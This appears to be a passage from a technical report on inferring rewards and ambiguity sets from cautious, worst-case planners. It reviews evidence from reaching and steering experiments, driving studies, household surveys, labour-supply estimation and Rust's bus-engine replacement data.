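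*Economics and Philosophy* published the critique in a 2009 special issue with several replies. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler questioned whether it is always rational to satisfy the standard axioms. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agreed that existing models had not shown Ellsberg's choices to be rational. He proposed that a rational person facing ambiguity aims for robustness rather than avoiding ambiguity, and that robust choice legitimately depends on context. In their *Rejoinder*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein credited the ambiguity literature with exposing gaps in the standard theory, which does not explain what makes a belief reasonable.

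An analyst who only wants to infer a reward does not need to decide whether the expert's caution is rational, because a correct model of that caution is equally useful either way. But if Nehring is right, an expert who is cautious when choosing from one set of options may be less cautious with another, so the analyst cannot assume that the same ambiguity set applies to both.

### Reaching against unpredictable forces

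Arm movements take less than a second but require many corrections, so they are closer to sequential decisions than urn bets are. The leading theory of movement, optimal feedback control, treats the brain as a nominal expert that minimises the average cost of errors and effort. A competing theory, robust control, treats it as minimising the worst-case cost, like the experts in Xue and colleagues' control problem. *Mini-max feedback control as a computational theory of sensorimotor control* (Ueyama, 2014) compared the two in simulations with different force fields. The worst-case controller was more stable and completed the task better.

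A worst-case controller has a higher feedback gain, so it responds more strongly to any distance between the hand and the target. This makes the hand move faster at the start and resist pushes more strongly. *Robust control in human reaching movements* (Crevecoeur, Scott and Cluff, 2019) tested this prediction in two experiments. After a single unpredictable disturbance, participants reached faster and resisted pushes more strongly in later movements. They also tensed opposing muscles, which strengthened their responses.

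The increased resistance worked against pushes in any direction, whereas someone who expected the same push again would have prepared for its direction in particular. *Reaching movements with robust or stochastic optimal control models* (Crevecoeur, 2019) describes simulations of both controllers and reports that the human results matched those of the robust one.

Maurus, Jackson and colleagues (2023), in *The nervous system tunes sensorimotor gains when reaching in variable mechanical environments*, tested whether this caution is all-or-nothing. Participants made 15 cm reaches with one arm in a robotic exoskeleton, which applied random forces to the elbow. The forces changed every 25 milliseconds and averaged zero. In the first experiment, 16 people reached faster while the random forces were on, and identical test pushes moved their hands less than before. In the second, 28 people faced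 forces with a standard deviation of 1 or 2 newton-metres. Their peak speed rose with the smaller forces and further with the larger ones. Maurus and colleagues concluded that people adjust their control along a continuum instead of switching to one fixed defensive strategy.

An expert with multiplier preferences would behave this way. For normally distributed disturbances with standard deviation $v$, moving their mean by $w$ adds a charge of $\theta w^2/(2v^2)$. This has the same form as the term $\kappa^2w^2$ in the problem of Xue and colleagues, with $\kappa^2=\theta/(2v^2)$, so doubling $v$ halves $\kappa$. In the one-dimensional version with $Q=3$, the gains are:

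| Disturbances | $\kappa$ | Gain of a worst-case planner | Gain of a nominal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | infinite | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Small | 4 | 1.79 | 1.73 |
| Twice as large | 2 | 2.00 | 1.73 |

The nominal planner's gain stays the same because, in a linear system with quadratic costs, random pushes that average zero do not change the best response to an error. But a real arm is not linear, and muscle noise grows with effort, so a more realistic nominal model might also predict some change in gain.

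A higher gain could also mean that a person cares more about staying on target, as in the control problem of Xue and colleagues. Maurus and colleagues kept the target and time limit the same throughout their study, which makes a change in the reward less likely. But participants may have started to care more about accuracy after random forces pushed their hands off course.

Comparing the two arms of one person comes closer to varying only what the planner knows. *Different Control Strategies Drive Interlimb Differences in Performance and Adaptation* reports that the non-dominant arm moved faster and with more force in an unfamiliar force field, although its model of the forces was less accurate. Its path deviated from a straight line about as much as the dominant arm's did. A worst-case planner would do the same with an arm it understands less well. But the two arms behaved alike when the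 forces appeared at random.

People may also be learning instead of guarding against the worst case. *A Very Fast Time Scale of Human Motor Adaptation* reports that people's corrections became tuned to an unpredictable force field within a single movement sequence and left after-effects. The paper proposes adaptive control, in which the brain revises its model of the forces during the movement, a kind of learning that the robust Bellman equation does not include.

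### Steering on narrow and wide roads

*Human Steering Control Under Unpredictable Disturbances* (Liu, Cooke and colleagues, 2026) studied how people steer a simple vehicle rather than how they move an arm. Participants sat on a sled that slid sideways under random disturbances, and they turned a steering wheel to keep a cartoon car on the road. The roads were 12, 15 or 20 cm wide, and each participant drove five test trials on each width, with two minutes of full-strength disturbances per trial. The abstract gives 22 participants, but the methods and analysis describe 24.

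In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the strength of drivers' corrections did not differ detectably between narrow, medium and wide roads, though the timing did, depending on the order of the roads. Liu and colleagues had reasoned that an efficient driver would relax on a wide road, where small errors do no harm. The car stayed on the narrow road 76% of the time, on the medium road 85% and on the wide road 94%. They interpret these results as control that mainly favours robustness, with a modest influence of efficiency.

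This interpretation is open to doubt, because a worst-case planner should also correct errors less strongly when they are penalised less. In the one-dimensional problem, reducing $Q$ from 3 to 0.75 halves the gain of both planners. Participants may have aimed for the middle of every road or kept up a habit. Liu and colleagues cite studies in which people kept using an old movement strategy even when another took less effort. The experiment also varied the penalty for errors while keeping the disturbances statistically the same, so it could not show how behaviour changes with uncertainty.

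### Inferring a driver's ambiguity set

Singh and colleagues infer a set of probability distributions directly from people's driving, along with the expert's cost function, which is the reward with its sign reversed. They assume that the expert has a coherent risk measure, which is equivalent to planning for the worst distribution in that set.

Their experiment used a driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Ten participants had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds the lead car did nothing, accelerated, braked or changed lanes, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. Participants knew the four manoeuvres but not their probabilities. Each participant practised for about a minute, then drove for one minute to train the models and another to test them.

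The learner represents the driver's set by a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each manoeuvre, so it is an interval set with eight unknown limits. The cost is a weighted sum of six features, including distance from the leader, difference in speed and jerky acceleration. The learner then works as follows:

1. Group the driver's recorded controls into 15 typical short manoeuvres for the next decision and 5 for the one after.
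2. Guess the eight limits and the six weights.
3. Working backwards from the second decision, compute the worst-case cost of each option over the interval set.
4. Give options with lower worst-case costs exponentially higher probabilities, as in a soft policy.
5. Adjust the limits and weights to make the driver's recorded choices more probable, and repeat from step 3.

Step 3 uses a two-decision version of the soft robust Bellman equation that Mai and Jaillet later derived for general decision processes. Majumdar and colleagues published an earlier version of the method in 2017, using a simpler game. That version derived limits on the set from the mathematical conditions for an optimal choice. The newer method can handle longer plans but loses the earlier version's convergence guarantees.

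Behaviour cannot determine both the ambiguity set and an unrestricted reward, so the method needs strong assumptions. It assumes that the driver fears the same probabilities in every situation. Sudden braking by the leader does little harm when the cars are far apart but could cause a crash when they are close. This difference helps the learner distinguish the probabilities the driver fears from the driver's reward, provided that the six features include everything the driver cares about.

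The comparison model was standard MaxEnt, which is risk-neutral, with the true probabilities of the leader's manoeuvres. On the test minute, the risk-sensitive model predicted the distance between the cars better for all ten drivers. The improvement ranged from 2.6% to 22.0% and averaged about 11%. The most cautious driver kept about six car lengths behind the leader. When this driver came closer than four lengths, the risk-sensitive model correctly predicted braking with a probability of about 0.89, while the risk-neutral model predicted that the driver would more likely close the gap further.

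For this driver, the inferred probability of the leader braking ranged from about 0.5 to 0.85, which excludes the true probability of 0.3. The driver therefore does not look like a robust expert whose ambiguity set surrounds an accurate estimate. Pessimism may explain much of the behaviour, and a model of a nominal expert who overestimated the chance of braking might predict it almost as well. Singh and colleagues compared their model only with one that used the true probabilities, so the size of the improvement does not show whether the driver considered a range of probabilities or held a single wrong estimate.

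Another driver often braked in advance, but the learner inferred a very low probability that the leader would brake and a wide range for the probability that it would accelerate. This is odd, since the obvious reason to brake early is that the leader might slow down. The learner may have compensated for an error in the set with an error in the cost.

The choice of model also changed this driver's inferred preferences. The weight on not falling too far behind was 0.23 under the risk-neutral model and 0.64 under the risk-sensitive one. For the most cautious driver, it was 0.56 and 0.52. Assuming risk neutrality can therefore change the weights inferred for a real person a lot or very little. There is no independent measure of either driver's preferences, so the risk-sensitive model's better predictions do not prove that its weights are correct.

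### Caution when the odds are known

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their game may involve either ambiguity or risk, because drivers could learn the odds during practice. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) varied how much people were told about the odds. In an online survey, 30 people imagined driving a rental car towards a yellow traffic light. Running a red light would cost $500, but stopping would make them late and lead to a smaller fine. The light turned red either 5% or 95% of the time. Participants were told only that the light might turn red, how many previous cars it had turned red for, or the exact probability.

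At 5%, accelerating was better on average, but most participants stopped at every level of information, even when they knew the exact odds. Ambiguity cannot explain their caution when the odds were stated, unless they distrusted the number. Participants always saw the vaguest question first, so some may have repeated their earlier answer.

Kwon and colleagues explained the results with prospect theory, a model of risky choice from behavioural economics. Losses can count for more than equal gains, and a loss with probability $p$ gets the weight

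$$w(p)=\frac{p^\delta}{(p^\delta+(1-p)^\delta)^{1/\delta}}$$

With $\delta=0.7$, a 5% chance gets a weight of about 11% in prospect theory. A robust expert who thought the probability could be as high as 11% would give the ticket the same weight, so a single choice cannot distinguish the two explanations. But the distortion in prospect theory, unlike the robust expert's, remains when the odds are known.

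This model predicted choices much better than a soft nominal model when the light rarely turned red, and the two did about equally well when the light usually turned red. With the rewards fixed, a soft nominal expert can never choose the worse option more than half the time. A learner that could change the rewards would fit the same choices by exaggerating how much people dislike getting a ticket.

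A second task tested caution in cooperation with a robot. People could build a stable tower of cups for 20 points, or an unstable one that earned 105 points if it stood but collapsed 80% of the time, for an average of 21 points. Most of the 50 people surveyed online chose the stable tower, and ten people who built towers in the laboratory chose it in 75% of trials. A robot programmed to account for this caution interfered less with its human partners, who finished sooner.

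Very little ambiguity is enough to explain these choices. A robust expert would pick the stable tower if the unstable one's success rate might be below 19%. The online participants had seen only five videos of the unstable tower, one of them successful, so they had good reason to doubt the exact rate. But a slight dislike of risk would produce the same choice, and participants who misjudged which tower was better would lose only one point on average. When Kwon and colleagues made the expected rewards in the driving survey very different, people chose the better option 93% of the time.

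### Changing the doubt while keeping the reward fixed

None of these experiments varies only the ambiguity while people make a long series of decisions. Urn experiments can vary the ambiguity while keeping the prize fixed, but each bet is a single choice. The main experiments by Kwon and colleagues also involve single choices. In the reaching studies, larger random forces changed both the actual disturbances and what participants could learn about them.

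The driving game could provide a cleaner test if experimenters paid drivers by a published score and told only half of them the probabilities of the leader's manoeuvres. If robust drivers believed these probabilities, their inferred ranges would shrink and their cost weights would stay the same. Risk-averse drivers would remain as cautious as before.

Pessimistic drivers would also change their behaviour after learning the odds, so separating them from robust drivers requires another comparison. Experimenters could leave the odds unannounced and change the score so that drivers lose more points for falling behind than for a collision. A robust driver's worst case would switch from the leader braking to the leader accelerating, while a pessimist would still expect braking. Changing the score also changes the reward, but by an amount the experimenter knows. The recordings would have to be longer,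 because Singh and colleagues found that one minute of training data was not enough to determine their most cautious driver's range.

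## Evidence from markets, surveys and professional decisions

An experimenter in a laboratory can announce the odds or publish a score, but economists who study savers, workers and managers usually see only what people chose and what happened next. To infer preferences from these records, they have to fix something in advance, such as the nominal model, the discount factor, how much the person doubts that model, or the reward. What they can learn about robust planning depends largely on which of these they fix.

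### What a doubtful consumer would have feared

*Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers* proves that behaviour and asset prices cannot determine both a consumer's nominal model and $\theta$, the strength of the consumer's doubt. In the same paper, Christensen fixes $\theta$ and calculates what a robust consumer would have feared in each quarter from 1947 to 2018.

The data are US consumption growth and the ratio of consumption to earnings. Christensen's nominal model combines four forecasting models, each of which predicts the next quarter linearly from the current one. Their weights depend on the current state of the economy, so the combined forecast can become more uncertain in bad times. For comparison, he repeats the analysis using a single linear model with constant volatility.

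Christensen estimates only the nominal model. He assumes utility is the logarithm of consumption and sets the discount factor to 0.98 a year and $\theta$ to 7.367. These values imply a return of about 3% on a 30-year bond. They also make the worst-case model hard to rule out, because a statistician would need about 32 more years of data to halve the chance of confusing it with the nominal one.

The table shows how much lower annual consumption growth is under the worst-case model than under the nominal model, in percentage points:

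| | Single linear model | Mixture of four models |
|---|---|---|
| Outside recessions | 0.36 | below 0.3 |
| Around recessions | 0.36 | about 0.5 to 0.8 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.36 |

With the mixture, the worst-case model also has a much fatter left tail in bad times than in good ones, so the consumer gives more weight to a collapse in consumption. This happens even though the consumer's attitude to doubt, set by $\theta$, is constant. The nominal model has a longer left tail in bad times, and planning for the worst exaggerates it.

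The consumption example from the discussion of $\theta$ gives a rough idea of the effect. The gap in quarterly growth there was $v^2/(\theta(1-\gamma))$, where $v$ is the standard deviation of growth. With Christensen's values, a standard deviation of 0.58% gives an annual gap of 0.36 percentage points. If the standard deviation rises by half, the gap more than doubles, to about 0.8 points. An analyst who assumed a nominal consumer would have to attribute this extra caution to a dislike of risk that grows in every recession.

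Christensen takes consumption as given and does not fit $\theta$ to any decision or price, so this application does not show that real consumers are robust. He notes that a fuller study would estimate $\theta$ from asset returns. He also compares the consumer's pessimism with other measures of uncertainty. Its correlation is 0.38 with an index of expected stock-market volatility and about 0.48 with a set of indices of macroeconomic uncertainty. A third series, which measures only how evenly the nominal model spreads its weight over the four forecasts, has higher correlations with the same indices, at 0.45 and about 0.56. That series involves no worst-case planning, so the correlations are not evidence for robustness in particular.

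### Household forecasts as a record of the worst case

Survey data can supply what Christensen had to hold fixed. Bhandari, Borovička and Ho (2025), in *Survey Data and Subjective Beliefs in Business Cycle Models*, use households' forecasts to measure their pessimism. In 2019 slides, Bhandari and colleagues describe the biases in these forecasts as large and systematic, and report that biases for different economic variables rise and fall together over the business cycle.

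Worst-case planning would produce this pattern. Under multiplier preferences, if an economic variable $z$ and the household's future value $V$ are jointly normal, the worst-case model shifts the expected value of $z$ by

$$\mathbb E^*[z]-\mathbb E[z]=-\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(z,V)}{\theta}$$

Households therefore overpredict any variable that tends to be high in bad times. A household that associates both unemployment and inflation with bad times will overpredict both, and a fall in $\theta$ will increase the two errors in the same proportion. There would be no reason to expect unrelated errors to move together like this.

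An analyst who knows the nominal model and how $z$ varies with $V$ can infer the strength of the doubt from the size of the bias. For Christensen's consumer with the single linear model, a gap of 0.36 points corresponds to a $\theta$ of 7.367. If a survey showed that such consumers underpredicted growth by 0.72 points, $\theta$ would be about half as large.

Bhandari and colleagues then put these beliefs into a model of the whole economy in which firms and workers take time to find each other. The working-paper version of *Survey Data and Subjective Beliefs in Business Cycle Models* reports that an increase in pessimism raises forecasts of unemployment and inflation, reduces demand and lowers economic activity. These effects are large, and pessimism therefore helps cause the downturns that households fear.

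The method works only if households report the forecast they use for planning, and even then it cannot distinguish robust households from pessimistic ones. If households report their best estimates instead, the bias is an error in the nominal model, and the survey provides no information about $\theta$. Bhandari and colleagues describe their work as a theory of subjective beliefs, and it allows for both optimism and pessimism. In the formula, optimism corresponds to a negative $\theta$, which a robust expert cannot have.

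Christensen also explains recessions differently from Bhandari and colleagues. His consumer becomes more pessimistic because the economy becomes harder to predict, while in their model the strength of pessimism itself can change. Surveys that ask for a range as well as a single forecast could help distinguish the two explanations. If Christensen is right, households' ranges should widen in recessions along with the bias in their forecasts.

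### Beliefs inferred from decisions to work

Most records of decisions come without a survey of beliefs, but An, Hu and Xiao (2018) show in *Dynamic Decisions under Subjective Expectations* that choices alone can sometimes reveal both a person's reward and the transition probabilities they believe in.

This is compatible with the earlier result that any belief fits the observed policy under some reward, because that result concerns an expert who behaves the same way at every date. An and colleagues study people whose choices change as they approach a final date, such as retirement, so each year works like a new environment with the same reward.

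Let $p_t(a|x)$ be the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $x$ in year $t$, and $s(x'|x,a)$ the believed probability of moving to state $x'$. For a soft policy with temperature 1, the change in the log-odds of two actions from one year to the next is

$$\ln\frac{p_t(a|x)}{p_t(b|x)}-\ln\frac{p_{t-1}(a|x)}{p_{t-1}(b|x)}=\gamma\sum_{x'}\big[s(x'|x,a)-s(x'|x,b)\big]\big[V_{t+1}(x')-V_t(x')\big]$$

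The reward has disappeared because it is the same in both years. The value functions are still unknown, but they also depend on the beliefs and on observed choice probabilities. With enough years of data, the analyst can eliminate them and solve for the beliefs, then use the beliefs to find the reward. The method requires several conditions:

- The discount factor and the distribution of the random part of choice are known.
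- The reward and the beliefs stay the same from year to year.
- The two actions lead to sufficiently different beliefs about the next state, and the choice probabilities change in enough different ways over time.
- The analyst already knows the person's beliefs for one combination of state and action.
- With $J$ states, the records cover at least $2J$ years.

An earlier version, *Dynamic Decisions under Subjective Beliefs* (An and Hu, 2016), required $2J+2$ consecutive years. It also showed that the last $J+1$ years are enough if one action has a reward of zero and the analyst knows all the person's beliefs about that action. For decisions without a final date, both papers require another state variable whose transition probabilities the person gets right.

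An and colleagues applied the method to a long-running US household survey, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics. The sample contains 1,767 women aged 39 to 60, each observed for at least six years. Every year the household decides whether the wife works. Its state is its income, which is low (up to $17,000), medium, or high (above $150,000). An and colleagues set the discount factor to 0.95 and assumed that all households share the same beliefs and that high-income households in which the wife works predict their income correctly.

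The estimated beliefs are far from the observed frequencies. When the wife does not work, next year's income is as follows:

| Income now | | Low next year | Medium next year | High next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Observed | 74.7% | 25.0% | 0.2% |
| | Believed | 39.4% | 35.5% | 25.2% |
| Medium | Observed | 6.9% | 92.1% | 1.1% |
| | Believed | 24.3% | 55.6% | 20.1% |
| High | Observed | 0.7% | 23.7% | 75.6% |
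| | Believed | 45.0% | 30.5% | 24.5% |

High-income households look like robust planners because they plan for a far greater risk of falling to a low income than the data support. But low-income households are optimistic. They put their chance of reaching a high income within a year at one in four, though this almost never happens. If low income is the worst state, these beliefs are more favorable than the observed frequencies, so they cannot be the worst case in any ambiguity set that contains those frequencies. These households could still be planning robustly around a mistaken nominal model, but worst-case planning alone does not explain their beliefs.

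Surveys of life expectancy have a similar problem. An and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle, which found that mistaken beliefs about mortality lead the young to save 30% too little and retirees to spend their savings 15% too slowly. Fear of an early death could explain the first error and fear of outliving one's savings could explain the second, but neither fear could explain both.

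The estimates may also exaggerate how wrong the households are. In simulations of 2,500 people with known beliefs of the same kind, the method estimated a believed probability of 0.6 as only 0.35 on average. Many other estimates were also pulled towards the middle, as the households' beliefs seem to be. These large differences in belief have little effect on behaviour, so the households' choices contain little information about their beliefs. At age 55, a woman in a low-income household works with a probability of 45.9% under the estimated beliefs, and would work with a probability of 47.5% if the household knew the observed frequencies. In high-income households, the probability would fall from 65.0% to 61.2%.

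The method recovered rewards much better. In the same simulations, its estimates of three reward parameters were almost exactly right on average, while a method that assumed correct beliefs missed them by 27%, 40% and 22%. These errors did not shrink as the sample grew from 300 people to 2,500. In the household data, assuming correct beliefs raised the estimated reward for working in a high-income household from 0.44 to 0.63, but with standard errors of 0.16 and 0.24, this difference could be due to chance.

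A robust household may also break the condition that beliefs stay the same. With interval sets, the worst-case model stays fixed as long as the household ranks its future states in the same order, so the method could recover that model. Under multiplier preferences, the worst-case model becomes less pessimistic as the stakes fall. The earlier doctor with $\theta=7.2$ plans for a success rate of 0.5 when success is worth 10 more than failure, but 0.67 when it is worth only 5 more. As a household nears retirement, it has less future income at stake, so its effective beliefs may change every year.

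### When to replace a bus engine

In 1987, the economist John Rust published a study of Harold Zurcher, who managed the maintenance of a fleet of buses. Each month, Zurcher could maintain a bus's engine, at a cost that grew with its mileage, or replace it at a fixed cost and reset the mileage to zero. Rust inferred these costs from Zurcher's decisions, assuming he knew how far the buses would travel. In this report's terms, Rust did inverse reinforcement learning with a soft nominal expert.

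*Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity*, by Maximilian Blesch and Philipp Eisenhauer, asks what a robust Zurcher would have done. They used 4,292 monthly records from 37 of Rust's buses to estimate the distribution of monthly mileage. Around this estimate they placed Kullback-Leibler balls, and they set the radius by the chi-squared rule as if Zurcher had 55 observations at each level of mileage. A higher confidence level gives a larger ball. For a bus with 75,000 miles since its last new engine, the results were:

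| Confidence level | Chance that the bus travels over 10,000 miles in a month, worst case | Chance that Zurcher keeps the engine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (nominal expert) | 1.2% | 25% |
| 50% | 1.7% | 33% |
| 95% | 2.5% | 43% |

The more Zurcher doubts his estimate, the longer he keeps an old engine. His worst case is heavy use, which wears out new engines too, so a replacement gives him fewer months of cheap maintenance.

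A simplified calculation that ignores discounting and chance gives nearly the same rule. Suppose a bus travels $\mu$ miles a month, maintenance costs $c$ per month for every mile on the engine, and a new engine costs $K$. Replacing the engine after $T$ months costs $K/T+c\mu T/2$ a month on average, which is lowest at a mileage of

$$\mu T=\sqrt{\frac{2K\mu}{c}}$$

With Blesch and Eisenhauer's costs and average use of about 3,100 miles a month, the formula gives a replacement at about 62,000 miles. In their simulation of a single bus, the nominal Zurcher made the first replacement at 60,000 miles, after 20 months, and the robust one waited another four months. If Zurcher plans for 25% heavier use than average, the formula gives about 70,000 miles.

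An analyst who assumed a nominal expert would misread this delay. To explain a replacement at 70,000 miles with average use, the analyst would have to infer an engine cost, relative to maintenance, of about 62, which is 25% above the model's true value of 50.

Blesch and Eisenhauer imposed the robustness in these results rather than estimating it from Zurcher's decisions. They also chose cost values higher than Rust's estimates. Under Rust's estimates, Zurcher's decisions depended mainly on signs of wear that the analyst cannot see, and doubt about mileage had no substantial effect on them. Rust's records therefore probably contain little information about whether Zurcher actually planned for the worst case.

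The ambiguity sets are also larger than the data require. Blesch and Eisenhauer pool all 4,292 observations to estimate a single mileage distribution shared by all buses. If a manager used all of these observations to judge the error in that estimate, the ambiguity set's radius would be 78 times smaller than with 55 observations, and the manager would behave almost like a nominal expert.

An analyst also cannot work out the right radius by asking what a sensible manager would do, because sensible managers with the same costs and data could choose different ambiguity sets. Blesch and Eisenhauer found that the nominal policy performed about 14% worse than expected under the worst-case distribution of the 95% set, but better than the robust policies when use was closer to the estimate. They then compared policies over many possible mileage distributions, with new samples of 55 observations for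 each. A manager who wants to maximise the lowest performance over all the distributions should choose a confidence level of 36%. One who wants to minimise the largest regret, the loss compared with the best policy for the true distribution, should choose 10%. One who gives all distributions equal weight should choose the nominal policy.

### Estimating an attitude instead of a reward

An analyst who already knows what an expert wants can use the expert's decisions to measure how they plan. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2023) gives a general framework for describing decision-makers with a few interpretable parameters. The framework first defines a standard for how decisions should be made, then uses it to describe how somebody actually makes them. The main example covers people with limited rationality, who may act suboptimally, hold biased beliefs and have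 incomplete knowledge of their environment.

In the treatment example, a natural parameter for the doctor's attitude to the nominal model is $\lambda=1/\theta$. A positive $\lambda$ shifts probability towards bad outcomes, a negative one shifts it towards good outcomes, and zero gives a nominal expert. Suppose the analyst knows that success is worth 10, failure 0 and the standard treatment 6, that the doctor's best estimate of the success rate is 0.8, and that the temperature is 1:

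| Patients who receive the new treatment | Implied value of the new treatment | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 5.0 | 0.28 |
| 88% | 8.0 | 0 |
| 95% | 8.9 | −0.17 |

An analyst who assumed a nominal doctor earlier inferred from the same 27% that the standard treatment was worth 9, so estimating $\lambda$ requires knowing the reward. Assuming a known reward is more realistic for some decisions than for others. A hospital may have agreed guidelines on how to weigh survival against side effects, but nobody has such guidelines for a household's decision about work.

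### When the analyst is the cautious one

Economists also use worst cases and ambiguity sets to make their own conclusions more robust. Blesch and Eisenhauer contrast their work with Thomas Jørgensen's 2021 method for measuring how much a study's results depend on parameters the analyst fixed beforehand. For the buses, an analyst might vary the assumed monthly mileage by 25% and report the resulting range of engine costs. Zurcher would still plan with a single estimate in each version, and only the analyst would be unsure what it was.

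A wide range of engine costs in such a study does not show whether Zurcher was cautious. If he was, the range may not include the true cost, because his worst case may lie outside the range of mileages that the analyst considered. The two kinds of doubt can also occur together. An analyst who suspects that Zurcher was robust, but does not know his ambiguity set, could calculate the engine cost for several confidence levels and report all the results.

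### Real stakes and no answer key

The drivers and tower builders in the experiments risked only points or small imaginary fines. A household's decision about work, by contrast, changes its income for a year, and a manager who replaces engines too early or too late wastes money. These people have good reason to think about what could go wrong, and many of them face the same decision repeatedly. Surveys can also measure their beliefs directly, which a record of choices does not.

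Mai and Jaillet compared learned rewards with the true reward in their simulations. An analyst cannot do this for a real household because nobody knows its true reward for working, and checking that the learned reward predicts accurately is only a partial substitute.

At Zurcher's garage, an analyst could get closer to an answer by checking invoices for the price of an engine, although these would not show the cost of a breakdown or of a bus off the road. A stronger test would be to change what the manager knows. If the company moved its buses to a fixed timetable that guaranteed 3,100 miles a month, a robust manager who had planned for 25% heavier use would start replacing engines at about 62,000 miles instead of 70,000. A nominal manager who had waited until 70,000 miles because engines were expensive would continue to do so.
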